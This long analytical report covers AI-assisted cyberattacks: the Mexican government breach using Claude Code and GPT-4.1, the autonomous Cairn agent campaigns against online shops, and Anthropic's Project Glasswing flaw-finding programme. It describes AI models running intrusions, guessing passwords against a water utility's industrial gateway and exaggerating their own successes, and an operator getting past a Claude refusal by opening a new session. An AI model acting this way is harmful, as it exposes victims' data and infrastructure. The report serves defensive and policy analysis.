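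Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican* gives the main figures from the technical report. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the attacker broke into nine government agencies. They typed 1,088 prompts in 34 sessions, which Claude turned into 5,317 commands on the agencies' computers, about five per prompt. Claude Code ran about 75% of the attacker's commands on those machines. This figure counts commands, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's estimate of how much of the work Claude did in the espionage campaign.

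The attacker used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model released in April 2025, mainly as an analyst. A 17,550-line program sent the model data from 305 internal servers, and the model produced 2,597 reports on those servers. Gambit's chief strategy officer, Curtis Simpson, said the reports identified which machines the attacker should target next and which passwords to use. The attacker then gave the reports to Claude, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. OpenAI said its models had refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules, which is hard to reconcile with Gambit's count of reports.

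Gambit also recovered more than 400 attack scripts and 20 exploits, each written for a different known vulnerability. It found no sign that the attacker needed a zero-day.

Accounts differ on how many people were involved. Hackread describes a lone hacker, and Live Science describes a small group. Maschmeyer, who wrote before the technical report came out, calls them a hacktivist collective, which implies a political motive. One person could have typed all 1,088 prompts, since at five minutes each they would take about 90 hours, spread over about two and a half months. Gambit has not identified the attacker but does not think a foreign government was involved.

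The attacker's behaviour suggests a motive of fraud at least as much as a political one. They were looking for government identities, and they had Claude build a program that produced false tax certificates from real taxpayers' details. *USMCA in the age of AI* (Miranda, 2026) reports that the attacker could not forge the certificates' digital seal, so the documents would deceive only people who did not check it. One of the attacker's prompts began, "Make a Python or something like that". Miranda judges that they had intermediate knowledge of security but used AI tools skilfully.

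### How many records the attacker took

| Source | What the attacker reached or copied |
|---|---|
| Federal tax authority | 195 million taxpayer records and 52 million directory entries |
| Mexico City civil registry | 220 million records |
| Vehicle registry | 15.5 million records |
| Property registers | 3.6 million records of owners and 2.28 million of properties |
| State of Jalisco | 37 database servers, with health records and data on victims of domestic violence |

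All these figures come from Gambit, but news reports differ on some of them. Live Science quotes a list with only "295 civil records", which must be an error, since a registry of births, deaths and marriages in a city of nine million people holds far more. *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* (Paganini, 2026) gives an earlier count of ten agencies and a financial institution.

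The number of records also differs from the number of people affected. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so the 195 million taxpayer records must include companies, duplicates, or people who have died or moved abroad. Live Science's quotation calls the records "identities", which overstates the size of the breach.

It is also unclear how much of the data the attacker copied and how much they could access but did not copy. Gambit put the stolen data at 150 gigabytes. That is about 360 characters for each tax and civil record, even if nothing else was taken, which is enough for a name, an address and a few numbers but not a full tax file. The attacker may have copied only short entries, compressed the data, or left much of it uncopied.

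### The water utility

One of the nine victims was the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Gambit asked Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, to examine that part of the campaign. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files from the attack, mostly AI-written scripts.

The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to explore it. Nothing suggests they were interested in the water equipment. Claude found a server that connected the office network to industrial systems and identified it as a valuable target and a possible route to critical infrastructure. It read the manufacturer's documentation, drew up lists of likely passwords and tried them in bulk. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the industrial systems.

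Dragos therefore does not regard the case as a new kind of threat to industrial equipment. The techniques were all publicly documented, and Claude had no special method for attacking water systems. But it saved the attacker time and supplied knowledge the attacker lacked. Claude identified the important server within hours, which would normally have taken a person considerably longer by hand. It also cut the time needed to build attack tools from days or weeks to hours, partly by rewriting them as soon as something failed.

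The attempt shows how a model can widen an attack beyond what its user intended. A thief on the office network who did not recognize the server would probably have ignored it. A password stopped this attack, but an intruder might have reached the controls of a utility that still used the manufacturer's default password.

### What the agencies said

Several of the agencies disputed that they had been breached. The national electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months. The state government of Jalisco denied a breach and said the attack had affected only federal networks. Mexico's digital agency would not discuss the case but said cybersecurity was a priority. The tax authority did not immediately comment to Bloomberg, but Rankiteo's *Monterrey Water Utility and Civil Registry of Mexico*, a brief secondhand summary, lists it among those that denied the breach.

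Other official statements are hard to connect to the case. In December 2025, before Gambit published anything, Mexican officials said they were investigating breaches at several public institutions. In October 2026, El Economista's *Filtran datos en el IMSS, SAT e Hipotecaria Federal* (2026) reported a data leak at the tax authority and two other institutions, and 60 checks that the Anti-Corruption Ministry carried out between September 2025 and June 2026. That period includes the whole campaign, but the leak may have been a separate incident.

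The attacker's own logs are much stronger evidence than the denials. An organisation that missed an intruder may honestly report that there was none, and Dragos studied the files from the water utility itself. Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts involved, and OpenAI banned the attacker's accounts too. The size of the loss is less certain than the intrusion. Gambit is the only source for the record counts, and it had a strong reason to want attention because it announced the breach and $61 million in funding on the same day.

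### Why older models were enough

When the breach became public, Claude Opus 4.6 was one of Anthropic's newest models. The attacker had started two months earlier, so they probably did most of the work with an older model. Even Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts to complete The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's simulation of a small company's network. A model that could not take over a simulated small company by itself would seem unlikely to get into nine government agencies.

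One reason is that a person was helping. In the institute's tests, the model works alone and fails if it gets stuck. The attacker in the Mexican breach could suggest another approach, consult a different model, or give up on one agency and try the next. The attacker also asked Claude where else to find government identities, which suggests that some of the targets were found by chance. Breaking into any one of many agencies takes much less skill than breaking into a particular one.

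The agencies were also poorly protected. Gambit's researchers thought updating old software, changing passwords and dividing the networks into smaller parts could have stopped the campaign. The React2Shell case later in this report covers why organisations take so long to patch.

Once the attacker was inside, the value of the data made the breach serious. As Miranda points out, the law requires people and companies to give the tax authority their details, so a single agency holds records on almost everyone who earns or trades in the country. This concentration of records raises the loss per success in the loss identity. A criminal who broke into small firms with 1,000 customers each would need 195,000 break-ins to reach the same 195 million records.

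Finally, AI did the analysis that a large theft requires, which here meant working out what 305 unfamiliar servers contained and which were worth more effort. GPT-4.1 wrote 2,597 reports during a campaign of about ten weeks. At half an hour per report, a human analyst would have needed about 1,300 hours, or 32 working weeks. Language models could read and summarise files, an ordinary office skill, long before they could attack a well-protected network, and tests of hacking skill largely leave it out.

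It is not known how much harm the exposure has caused. In February 2026 Gambit could not say what, if anything, the attacker had done with the stolen identities. Simpson expected the agencies to need weeks or months to recover. The people in the records may be at risk of fraud for much longer, since they cannot change their dates of birth or their parents' names. There is no public estimate of the breach's financial cost, so it can't be ranked against WannaCry or NotPetya.

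### Efficiency and effectiveness

Maschmeyer, who teaches cybersecurity policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that AI makes attacks more efficient but not necessarily more effective. An efficient attack takes little time and labour, while an effective one reliably gets into the system the attacker wants, produces the intended result there unnoticed, and helps achieve a larger goal. For example, a spy agency that needs the plans for one aircraft gains nothing from quick access to a thousand firms that don't have them.

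Maschmeyer argues that attackers mainly have to deceive, while defenders mainly have to detect. Language models are good at finding patterns in large amounts of data, which helps defenders at every stage and helps attackers look for flaws. But Maschmeyer thinks models are poor at original and deceptive work, so they are less useful for writing exploits and even less useful for manipulating a system unnoticed. As an example, he cites Xbow, an AI system that in June 2025 reached the top of a leaderboard for people who report software flaws. Most of the nearly 1,000 flaws it had submitted were of the simpler kinds.

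Maschmeyer expects defenders' advantage over attackers to grow as the stakes rise, because organisations with more to lose tend to have larger networks, which give defensive AI more data to work with. AI should then be most useful to criminals who attack weakly protected victims and least useful to states that attack each other.

The espionage campaign fits this because most of the attempts failed, the tools were familiar ones that good defenders can recognise, and the model's false reports added to the operators' work. Maschmeyer concludes that automation would most likely have failed if the group had wanted one specific target.

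Spies who work by hand also fail, and nobody has compared their success rate with this group's, so we can't tell whether automation made the group less effective. Anthropic was also closing the group's accounts as it found them, which may have ended some attempts that would have succeeded.

Greater efficiency can also make an attacker more effective when it has many targets. Suppose that "a handful" means five successes. The group's chance of getting into any particular organisation would then be about 17%, but its chance of getting into at least one of the 30 would be over 99% if the attempts were independent. Low-effort attempts at many large technology companies would be a good strategy for a group that wanted useful secrets from any of them. The break-ins that Anthropic confirmed are also evidence against Beaumont's view that the effect should have been zero, although they do not show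 that China gained anything of strategic value.

Maschmeyer admits that the Mexican breach is the harder case for the theory, but answers that it belongs at the low end of cyber conflict, where AI should help most. In an article published two days before Gambit's technical report, Maschmeyer complained that the company had given no technical details. The details in the report mostly support Maschmeyer, since the vulnerabilities were known, the techniques were public, and a person directed the work one prompt at a time. Maschmeyer sees this human direction as a bottleneck, but about 90 hours of typing is not much work for breaching nine agencies, and more autonomous attacks such as the Cairn campaign have since reduced the need for it.

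Maschmeyer also argues that the scale of the breach was not unusual, because a group of human hackers called Chronus had taken more than 15 times as much data from the Mexican government. This comparison is weak, partly because the 2.3 terabytes attributed to Chronus is a private firm's figure that the authorities have not confirmed. Particle News' *Mexico's Digital Agency Says No New Federal Data Leak After 'Chronus' Claims* reports that the agency attributed the files to earlier leaks from outside contractors' old systems. The same firm estimated that the files concerned up to 36.5 million people, far fewer than the number of tax records in the AI-assisted breach, so the volume of data is a poor measure of what a theft exposes. The Chronus case does suggest that people could obtain Mexican government data without AI, in which case not all of the loss counts as uplift.

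Maschmeyer's position on strategic effect holds up well. No public account describes a government service that stopped or a policy that changed because of the breach, and the one attempt that might have had physical consequences failed at a login page. But the attacker seems to have wanted identities and got an enormous number of them, so the operation was effective by the attacker's own standard.

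The case also does not fit the idea that organisations with more to lose are better protected. Few organisations in Mexico have more to lose than the tax authority, yet an attacker of middling skill got in with the help of old vulnerabilities. Maschmeyer's theory assumes that defenders patch their systems and adopt AI, and under it those who do neither may lose. The general advantage of defence offers little protection to a country whose central agencies are among them.

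The lack of strategic effect may also have been the attacker's choice. Simpson said someone with the same access could have deleted all the data and made the systems unrecoverable. If that is right, a saboteur could have done serious damage to the Mexican state with the same models and the same 20 exploits. NotPetya's makers similarly did serious damage with an exploit that the NSA had used only for spying.

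Maschmeyer attributes AI's weaknesses in attack to the nature of language models and expects them to persist unless developers move to a different kind of system. Tests in late 2026 had mixed results. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did original research to get through the Zero Energy network, which is unexpected on Maschmeyer's account. But in Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at evading detection, the skill most important to the argument about deception.

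## The Cairn campaign: 1,200 websites attacked for about $5,000

From 25 September to mid-October 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to try to break into more than 1,200 websites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The agents got into sites belonging to more than 100 companies, according to Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026). The hacker gave them instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters and left them to do almost everything else, whereas the attacker in the Mexican breach typed more than a thousand prompts to get into nine agencies.

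### From a short instruction to a break-in

The agents ran on Cairn, a free, open-source program that coordinates AI models working on a problem. Snorre Fagerland, the researcher at the security company NorForge who discovered the campaign, explains how it works in *Inside Cairn* (2026). The user gives Cairn a starting point, such as a web address, and a goal. An agent investigates, writes what it finds on a shared list and decides what to try next. Other agents read the same list and add to it, and they all continue until they reach the goal or give up. A person can add hints but does not have to.

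Cairn can work on many kinds of problem. Its author, who uses the name le1xia0, wrote that it "was not designed for hacking attacks". The campaign's operator seems to have connected Cairn to models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and to Anthropic's Claude Code.

Software apparently prepared the list of victims too. A typical task described the sites to the agents as real online shops in four countries, with traffic between 200,000 and 1.5 million, and said an automated check had confirmed they accepted orders. The operator had thus automated a crude version of the search for profitable victims, which Herley counts among an attacker's costs.

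Reuters describes a single hacker, while Fagerland calls the source a group. Fagerland links 14 Cairn control panels and more than 1,100 attack projects to that source, with high confidence that the activity is malicious. One person could plausibly have run it all, since the agents needed so little attention.

### Why a researcher could watch

The developer slabb ran a copy of Cairn and found that the web page used to control it comes without a login (*The control panel behind a 100-site AI hacking spree has no login*, 2026). Anyone who finds the page can read it unless the owner has added protection.

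In September Gambit, the company that had uncovered the Mexican breach, reported that a criminal was using Cairn. NorForge then used commercial search engines that index internet-connected machines to look for open panels. From about 2 October it found more than 20 that it judged likely to be malicious. These panels listed the targets, the instructions, the weaknesses the agents had discovered and whether each attack had worked. One task contained the password to the attacker's data storage. Some of the other open panels belonged to legitimate security testers, so their clients' weaknesses were also publicly visible.

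NorForge did not name the victims. Reuters read the hacker's Cairn records independently, identified companies from them and asked those companies what had happened. This is a better check than most claims about AI-run attacks get. But the records are largely the agents' own reports, and agents can report successes that did not happen, as Claude did in the 2025 espionage campaign.

### $4 an attempt, $50 a break-in

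Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters story, gives Fagerland's estimate that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens. The other figures follow from that:

- $5,000 ÷ 1,200 attempts = about $4.20 per attempt
- 100 break-ins ÷ 1,200 attempts = about 8.3%, or one in 12
- $5,000 ÷ 100 break-ins = $50 per break-in

These figures are rough, because both counts are minimums and some attacks were probably still running when Fagerland counted. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) gives a similar cost, about $5 per project. The estimate covers only the models. The operator also had to pay for servers, assemble the list of shops and set up the system. Making money from the access would take more work.

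A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. A hundred would take 2,300 hours of agent work, so the operator must have had four or five running at once on average, even without counting the failures. A person working 40 hours a week would need more than a year to work that many hours, although a skilled person might not need as many.

A human attacker earning only $10 an hour would work five hours for $50. To match the agents' price at the same success rate, the person would have to make 12 attempts in that time, or one every 25 minutes. In three weeks, the Cairn operator started about eight times as many attacks as Murray and colleagues expected a ten-person ransomware group to start in a year, though a ransomware attack involves more work than breaking into a website.

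### Which victims become worth attacking

When one attempt in 12 succeeds, attackers cover their costs only if the average break-in earns them at least 12 times the cost of an attempt. The first three costs in this table are invented for comparison.

| Cost per attempt | Gain needed per break-in |
|---|---|
| $500 | $6,000 |
| $100 | $1,200 |
| $20 | $240 |
| $4.20, as in the Cairn campaign | $50 |

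Suppose a thief could make $300 from access to a medium-sized online shop. At $100 per attempt, attacking 1,200 such shops would cost $120,000 and bring in $30,000. At the Cairn price, the same attacks would cost $5,000, so shops of this size would become worth attacking.

The thief also has to turn the access into money. If that took $400 worth of work per shop, the attack would lose money even if the agents were free. An operator who breaks into 100 companies in three weeks may therefore spend most of the time selling the results rather than breaking in. The operator could avoid some of this work by selling the access itself. Medusa's operators offer brokers at least $100 for a way into a network, twice what the Cairn operator spent per break-in, though access to a company's website may be worth much less to a ransomware group than access to its internal network.

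### What the victims lost

The campaign provides unusually good figures for the number of attempts and the chance of success, but almost none for the third term of the loss identity, the loss per success.

Deere, the farm equipment maker, told Reuters that it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had "no indication that sensitive information was accessed". SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said it had contained the threat and that the hacker had reached a separate site that held only product support information. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a website that an outside supplier ran for it. Two smaller businesses acknowledged break-ins, and the other companies did not reply.

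If the companies' statements are right, the best-known victims lost little beyond the cost of investigating and cleaning up. But companies have reason to play down a breach, and statements made within days of one can turn out to be wrong. Reuters could not establish how much data, if any, the hacker took.

Clean-up alone could still cost far more than the attack. If 100 companies each spent $5,000 on it (an invented figure), the total would be $500,000, or $100 for every dollar the operator spent on AI.

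Further losses may follow. Fagerland thinks the operator wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems to profit from it later. A company that found the intruder in October may have prevented any theft, but others could lose their customers' card details months later. No total for the victims' losses had become public by early December.

### The other people using Cairn

People with different aims used the same program. One operator whom Fagerland watched stole a large collection of credit card data, and another told the agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange, though Reuters describes the robbery only as an attempt. Cryptocurrency appeals to thieves because they don't need a money mule to get it out of a bank. The card thief already had data to sell, whereas the most prolific operator had mainly collected access.

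Fagerland saw no obvious signs of government spying in the open panels, and supposed that state hackers would know how to secure theirs. In November, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a suspected case of government spying in *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026). Unit 42 has moderate confidence that the attackers were collecting intelligence for China.

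The attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September, and got access or data at 10 of them (Zorz, 2026, *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*). Cairn's records showed access to the details of more than a million members of a US teachers' union. At an industry standards body, the attackers overwrote a document for a vote under way. People had helped with some of the attacks. For example, one task came with passwords and other details that somebody must have collected beforehand.

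### Gambit's cases

Gambit's September report, *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026), describes a campaign with much clearer harm, reconstructed from a server the attacker had used. The attacker had been targeting online retailers since July with three AI tools: one to search for flaws, Cairn to carry out attacks and Hermes to manage the campaign. Between 10 and 15 September, they launched 105 attack projects and compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees, though Reuters puts the number at 25.

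The operator took at least 600,000 unexpired credit card records from two companies. They also planted skimmers, programs that copy customers' card details at the checkout. Among the companies whose harm Gambit could account for, Sela counts five with skimmers. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) reports 19 named victims and more than 100 other websites. The counts may differ because they cover different parts of the campaign.

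The agents also did damage that didn't benefit the attacker. At a bicycle retailer, a routine meant to remove traces of the break-in destroyed the retailer's data. The attacker wanted to steal quietly, so an attacker's aims are a poor guide to the damage when an agent makes a mistake.

The "$25 a company" in the title is the average cost of a completed search for flaws, not of a break-in. Sela estimates that the operator spent $12,000 to $18,000 on AI models over about seven weeks. If the 27 companies were the only victims, that would be $440 to $670 per break-in. The true cost was lower, because the operator had compromised at least tens of other companies since July. At an assumed price of 10 cents per card, 600,000 stolen cards would sell for $60,000, more than three times Sela's highest estimate of the spending.

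Gambit warned the victims and worked with other organisations to take down the attacker's servers. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, said the attacker kept creating new servers (InternetUA, *Хакер за допомогою ШІ-агентів викрав дані понад 600 тисяч банківських карток*, 2026).

Ransomware groups had also started using AI tools. In August, Gambit found that Russian-speaking extortionists had used Cursor, SpaceX's AI coding tool, to break into seven organisations, Reuters reported. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes a suspected ransomware operator who used Claude Code against six organisations in late June. Gambit linked the operator to two earlier break-ins. The tools and the counts differ, so these may be separate cases.

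In the Claude Code case, a person was still directing the attack. At one company the operator asked which databases mattered most, and Claude ranked them and copied some of the data. Choosing what to steal is one of the slow steps in a ransomware attack, so this help could save time even for an operator who already had access. In another intrusion Claude refused to continue, but the operator got around the refusal in a new session. At an Australian energy utility, Claude made a firewall unreachable while trying to change it, which could have alerted the victim.

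Gambit found a third kind of business in an operation called Zerofot, which collected 2,975 working passwords and access keys from 1,742 machines between 5 April and 23 May. Some of the keys were for AI services. An attacker could use those to run agents at someone else's expense, in which case even $4 per attempt would overstate the attacker's cost.

### Campaigns reported since

In November an operator searched 26 payment and affiliate companies for flaws, using the same search tool as Gambit's attacker. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Payment Cards From Three Payment Processors*, reports that the searches cost about $3 each. That price does not include the thefts that followed. SOCRadar, the security company that found the operator's exposed server, reports in *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026) that the operator took 737,793 cards from three processors. It has only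 medium confidence that Cairn agents stole them. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) reports that about 400,000 of the cards had not expired and that SOCRadar had not seen any of them for sale.

Attackers have used other software in the same way. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) describes a group linked to China whose agents targeted more than 200 organisations. Investigators confirmed that attackers were active after breaking into nine of them. SC Media reports that attackers deployed hundreds of agents against users of PaperCut, a print-management program, within days of an emergency patch.

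| Campaign in 2026 | Attacked | Broken into | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| NorForge's main operator, September–October | Over 1,200 sites | Over 100 companies | Not established |
| Gambit's retail case, 10–15 September | 105 projects | At least 27 companies | At least 600,000 cards across the whole campaign; one retailer's data destroyed |
| Unit 42's suspected spies, August–September | At least 19 organisations | 10 | Access to over a million members' records at one union |
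| ARTEX, reported in October | Over 200 organisations | 9 confirmed | No total given |
| SOCRadar's case, November | 26 companies | 3 processors with stolen cards | 737,793 cards |

The success rates can't be compared directly because they define success differently. Unit 42 counts any access or data obtained, the ARTEX figure includes only confirmed activity after a break-in, and the SOCRadar row includes only card thefts. The number of companies broken into is also a poor measure of harm. The attacker SOCRadar described took more cards from three processors than the one Gambit described took from two retailers, and the operator with by far the most break-ins has no confirmed thefts.

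### How much this counts against slow adoption

Saxe expected attackers to adopt AI gradually, and Hughes and colleagues found that forum members were still using agents mostly for dull administrative work in July 2026. Within three months, one operator was using an automated list to assign online shops to agents for attack, and other criminals and suspected spies were using the same free program. This is the strongest evidence that attackers can adopt AI quickly once it does most of the work of an attack. Google's investigators had reached a similar view from their own cases.

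The campaigns fit another part of Saxe's argument better, that a shortage of new exploits does not hold most attackers back. Unit 42 found that the attackers it studied relied on familiar weaknesses, and concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks but not their complexity. Fagerland was more impressed by a case in which the agents failed to get in through a large company's main application, then searched for related systems and spent hours finding a subtle flaw in one of them. He called this "not script kiddie stuff", meaning that a beginner with ready-made tools could not have done it. On either account the agents mainly replaced labour, and both can be right, since an agent that tries many ordinary approaches may sometimes find an unusual one.

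There may be fewer separate attackers than the number of reports suggests. Gambit's retail attacker and NorForge's main operator both wrote in Chinese, attacked online shops, and used Cairn with DeepSeek and Claude models. The campaign NorForge reported began three days after Gambit published its findings, while Gambit's attacker was setting up new servers. The two could be the same person, but these similarities do not prove it. NorForge also found more than 20 panels, but 14 belonged to one cluster, so there may be fewer attackers than panels. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) counts at least three attackers.

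NorForge, Gambit, SOCRadar and Palo Alto Networks all sell security products or services, so they benefit when customers fear AI attacks. Sela's report, for example, advises companies to buy security tools that match the speed of AI. This is a reason to be careful with broad claims such as Fagerland's "It's a new world now". There is less reason to doubt that the break-ins happened, because Reuters checked the records and some victims confirmed them. Gambit also found some of the skimmers on live websites. But Constantin had not independently verified Gambit's findings, and the reported size of the card theft depends on Gambit's own count.

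Researchers find only the criminals who leave their control panels unprotected, and these may differ from others in skill, choice of victims or success. The panels also don't show what share of criminals use agents, because nobody knows how many attackers work without them or keep their panels hidden. If one malicious Cairn panel in ten is open, the 20 that NorForge found would imply about 200 in total. If almost all are open, because the program comes without a login, NorForge may have seen most of them. Repeating the search might not resolve this, because operators who read about the discovery can add a password, so the number of open panels could fall while attacks increase.

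## Project Glasswing: from flaws found to patches released

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving defenders its strongest flaw-finding models before attackers have anything similar. It began in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. By November, Anthropic's models had reported almost 38,000 possible flaws in open-source software, and the people who maintain that software had released fixes for 629. Much of the gap comes from the work people have to do after a model reports a flaw.

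### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the OpenBSD operating system, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to the machine. Another, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

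The model could also write exploits for many of these flaws. Anthropic did not think its safeguards could reliably stop customers from misusing that skill, so it gave the model only to organisations whose software many others depend on. They included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, plus more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

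In June Project Glasswing added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so the partners had limited time to fix what they found. From August, business customers could scan their own code with the next model, Mythos 5. They had no direct access to the model, but used a tool that reported flaws and suggested patches. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a wider system of access tiers, which the Hugging Face case covers.

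Project Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within about a month. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Partners mostly fix their own products without publishing totals, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 10,000 flaws remain unfixed, though the open-source findings are easier to follow.

### The open-source findings in May

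By 22 May Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published that day, counts 23,019 candidates (suspected flaws that a model has reported, whether or not anyone has checked them). Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity.

Human reviewers, mostly at six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical in severity. If the rest were confirmed at the same rate, the 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

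Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 high or critical flaws, and they had patched 75. Other accounts give 97 patches, a figure from a public page where Anthropic counted 1,596 reported flaws of every severity (quoted in Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). The 97 patches include 22 for less serious flaws. Maintainers had therefore fixed about 14% of the serious flaws reported to them but only 2% of the others.

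| Stage | May, high or critical | May, all severities | 2 November, all severities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | About 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 | 629 |

Some reports skip the checking stage because maintainers ask for them unchecked. In May, 1,129 of the 1,596 reports were unchecked. Responsibility for rating severity also passes from the model to the outside firms and then to the maintainers.

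### Was it 217 fixes or 629?

The November column comes from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, last updated on 2 November. Its figures imply that maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, twice the share in May.

A week later VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gave a much lower figure of 217 fixes, with only 15 added since September. It counted entries marked "fixed" in a ledger that Anthropic publishes beside the dashboard. The dashboard counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis that compared the two. The ledger seems to lag behind, probably because Anthropic reveals a flaw's details only when its disclosure period ends.

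The dashboard is the better guide to the number of fixes. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), by VulnCheck's own researcher, reported that the dashboard showed 421 fixes in early September. Maintainers had therefore released about 208 more by November, not 15.

They still released only about 23 patches a week between May and November, and the pace hardly changed after September even though Anthropic was sending far more reports. At that rate, it would take nearly four years to patch the 4,458 reported flaws that remained unpatched in November, even if Anthropic sent no new reports.

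VulnCheck also misread the 1,654 ledger entries marked as duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The duplicates were a different problem, since some maintainers had received reports of the same bug more than once. Anthropic had to lower its total of reported flaws in November after removing these repeats.

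VulnCheck also counted how many of the flaws had been used in attacks. It credited Anthropic with 442 entries in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of attacks using two of them. VulnCheck concludes that the danger has been exaggerated, but the number would also be low if the flaws were fixed before attackers learned of them. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the models, so neither is neutral.

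The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches "weird" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. The ledger partly addresses this objection. For each flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the full description. Once the description is published, anyone can check that it produces the same string. A match shows that Anthropic did not rewrite the finding afterwards, but the hashes don't show that the thousands of undisclosed flaws are real or important.

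### Where the time goes

Confirming a finding is the first slow step. An outside firm has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. By November people had checked only 17% of the candidates. The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them. Some of the others were already known, but Anthropic says many were waiting because it lacked the capacity to report them.

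Maintainers may not consider a confirmed flaw important. The firms' 94.2% confirmation rate includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the code. Garrity compared Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' for the flaws where the ledger gave both. Claude had rated 91.5% of these flaws high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way.

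In October Anthropic tried to get around the first bottleneck with OSS Scanner, introduced in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The service sends reports straight to projects that sign up, without a human checking them first, so maintainers spend time on checks that Anthropic would otherwise have done.

The first large batch for curl, a program that transfers data for billions of devices, shows how much. On 5 November its maintainers received 45 reports at once. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the results after the team had gone through them all:

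| The maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug with no security risk | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 pointed to a real problem, but only 11% were about security. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, said the reports were high in quality but that the model was much too quick to call things vulnerabilities. The reports were also too long. The model itself had rated 44 of the 45 low severity, so it was not falsely warning of severe flaws. Curl has also been examined unusually closely, so serious flaws in it should be rare, and the same scanner might do better on neglected code.

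The second step is writing, testing and releasing the fix. Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only cover flaws that maintainers had already patched, so it leaves out any that were taking longer and still had no patch.

Most of this work falls on people with little time. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Maintainers were already tired of bad reports. Stenberg told Axios that fewer than 5% of the reports curl received in 2025 were legitimate (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026), and the project stopped paying rewards for reports. Their quality improved from about March 2026, but better reports take more work because each may need a fix, a situation Stenberg calls "high quality chaos" in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026).

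Money can help if it pays for people's time. In March, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others gave $12.5 million in grants to help maintainers handle the reports, according to the Atlantic Council. Anthropic's largest later contribution, announced in August, was a $35 million fund of credits for using Claude (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026)). The credits will help only where a model can do the work.

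By convention, someone who finds a flaw keeps it secret for 90 days so that the maintainer can fix it, or for about 45 days after a patch appears so that users can install it. The deadline pushes maintainers to fix flaws they would otherwise leave alone. In May, Anthropic said the patch count was low partly because most of the 90 days had yet to pass.

That explanation no longer holds. The 90 days from 22 May ended on 20 August, and the dashboard showed 421 patches soon after. Even if all of them fixed flaws reported by May, maintainers would have patched only 26% of those 1,596 flaws by the time the deadline had passed. Anthropic may miss some fixes that maintainers release without an announcement, but probably too few to change this conclusion.

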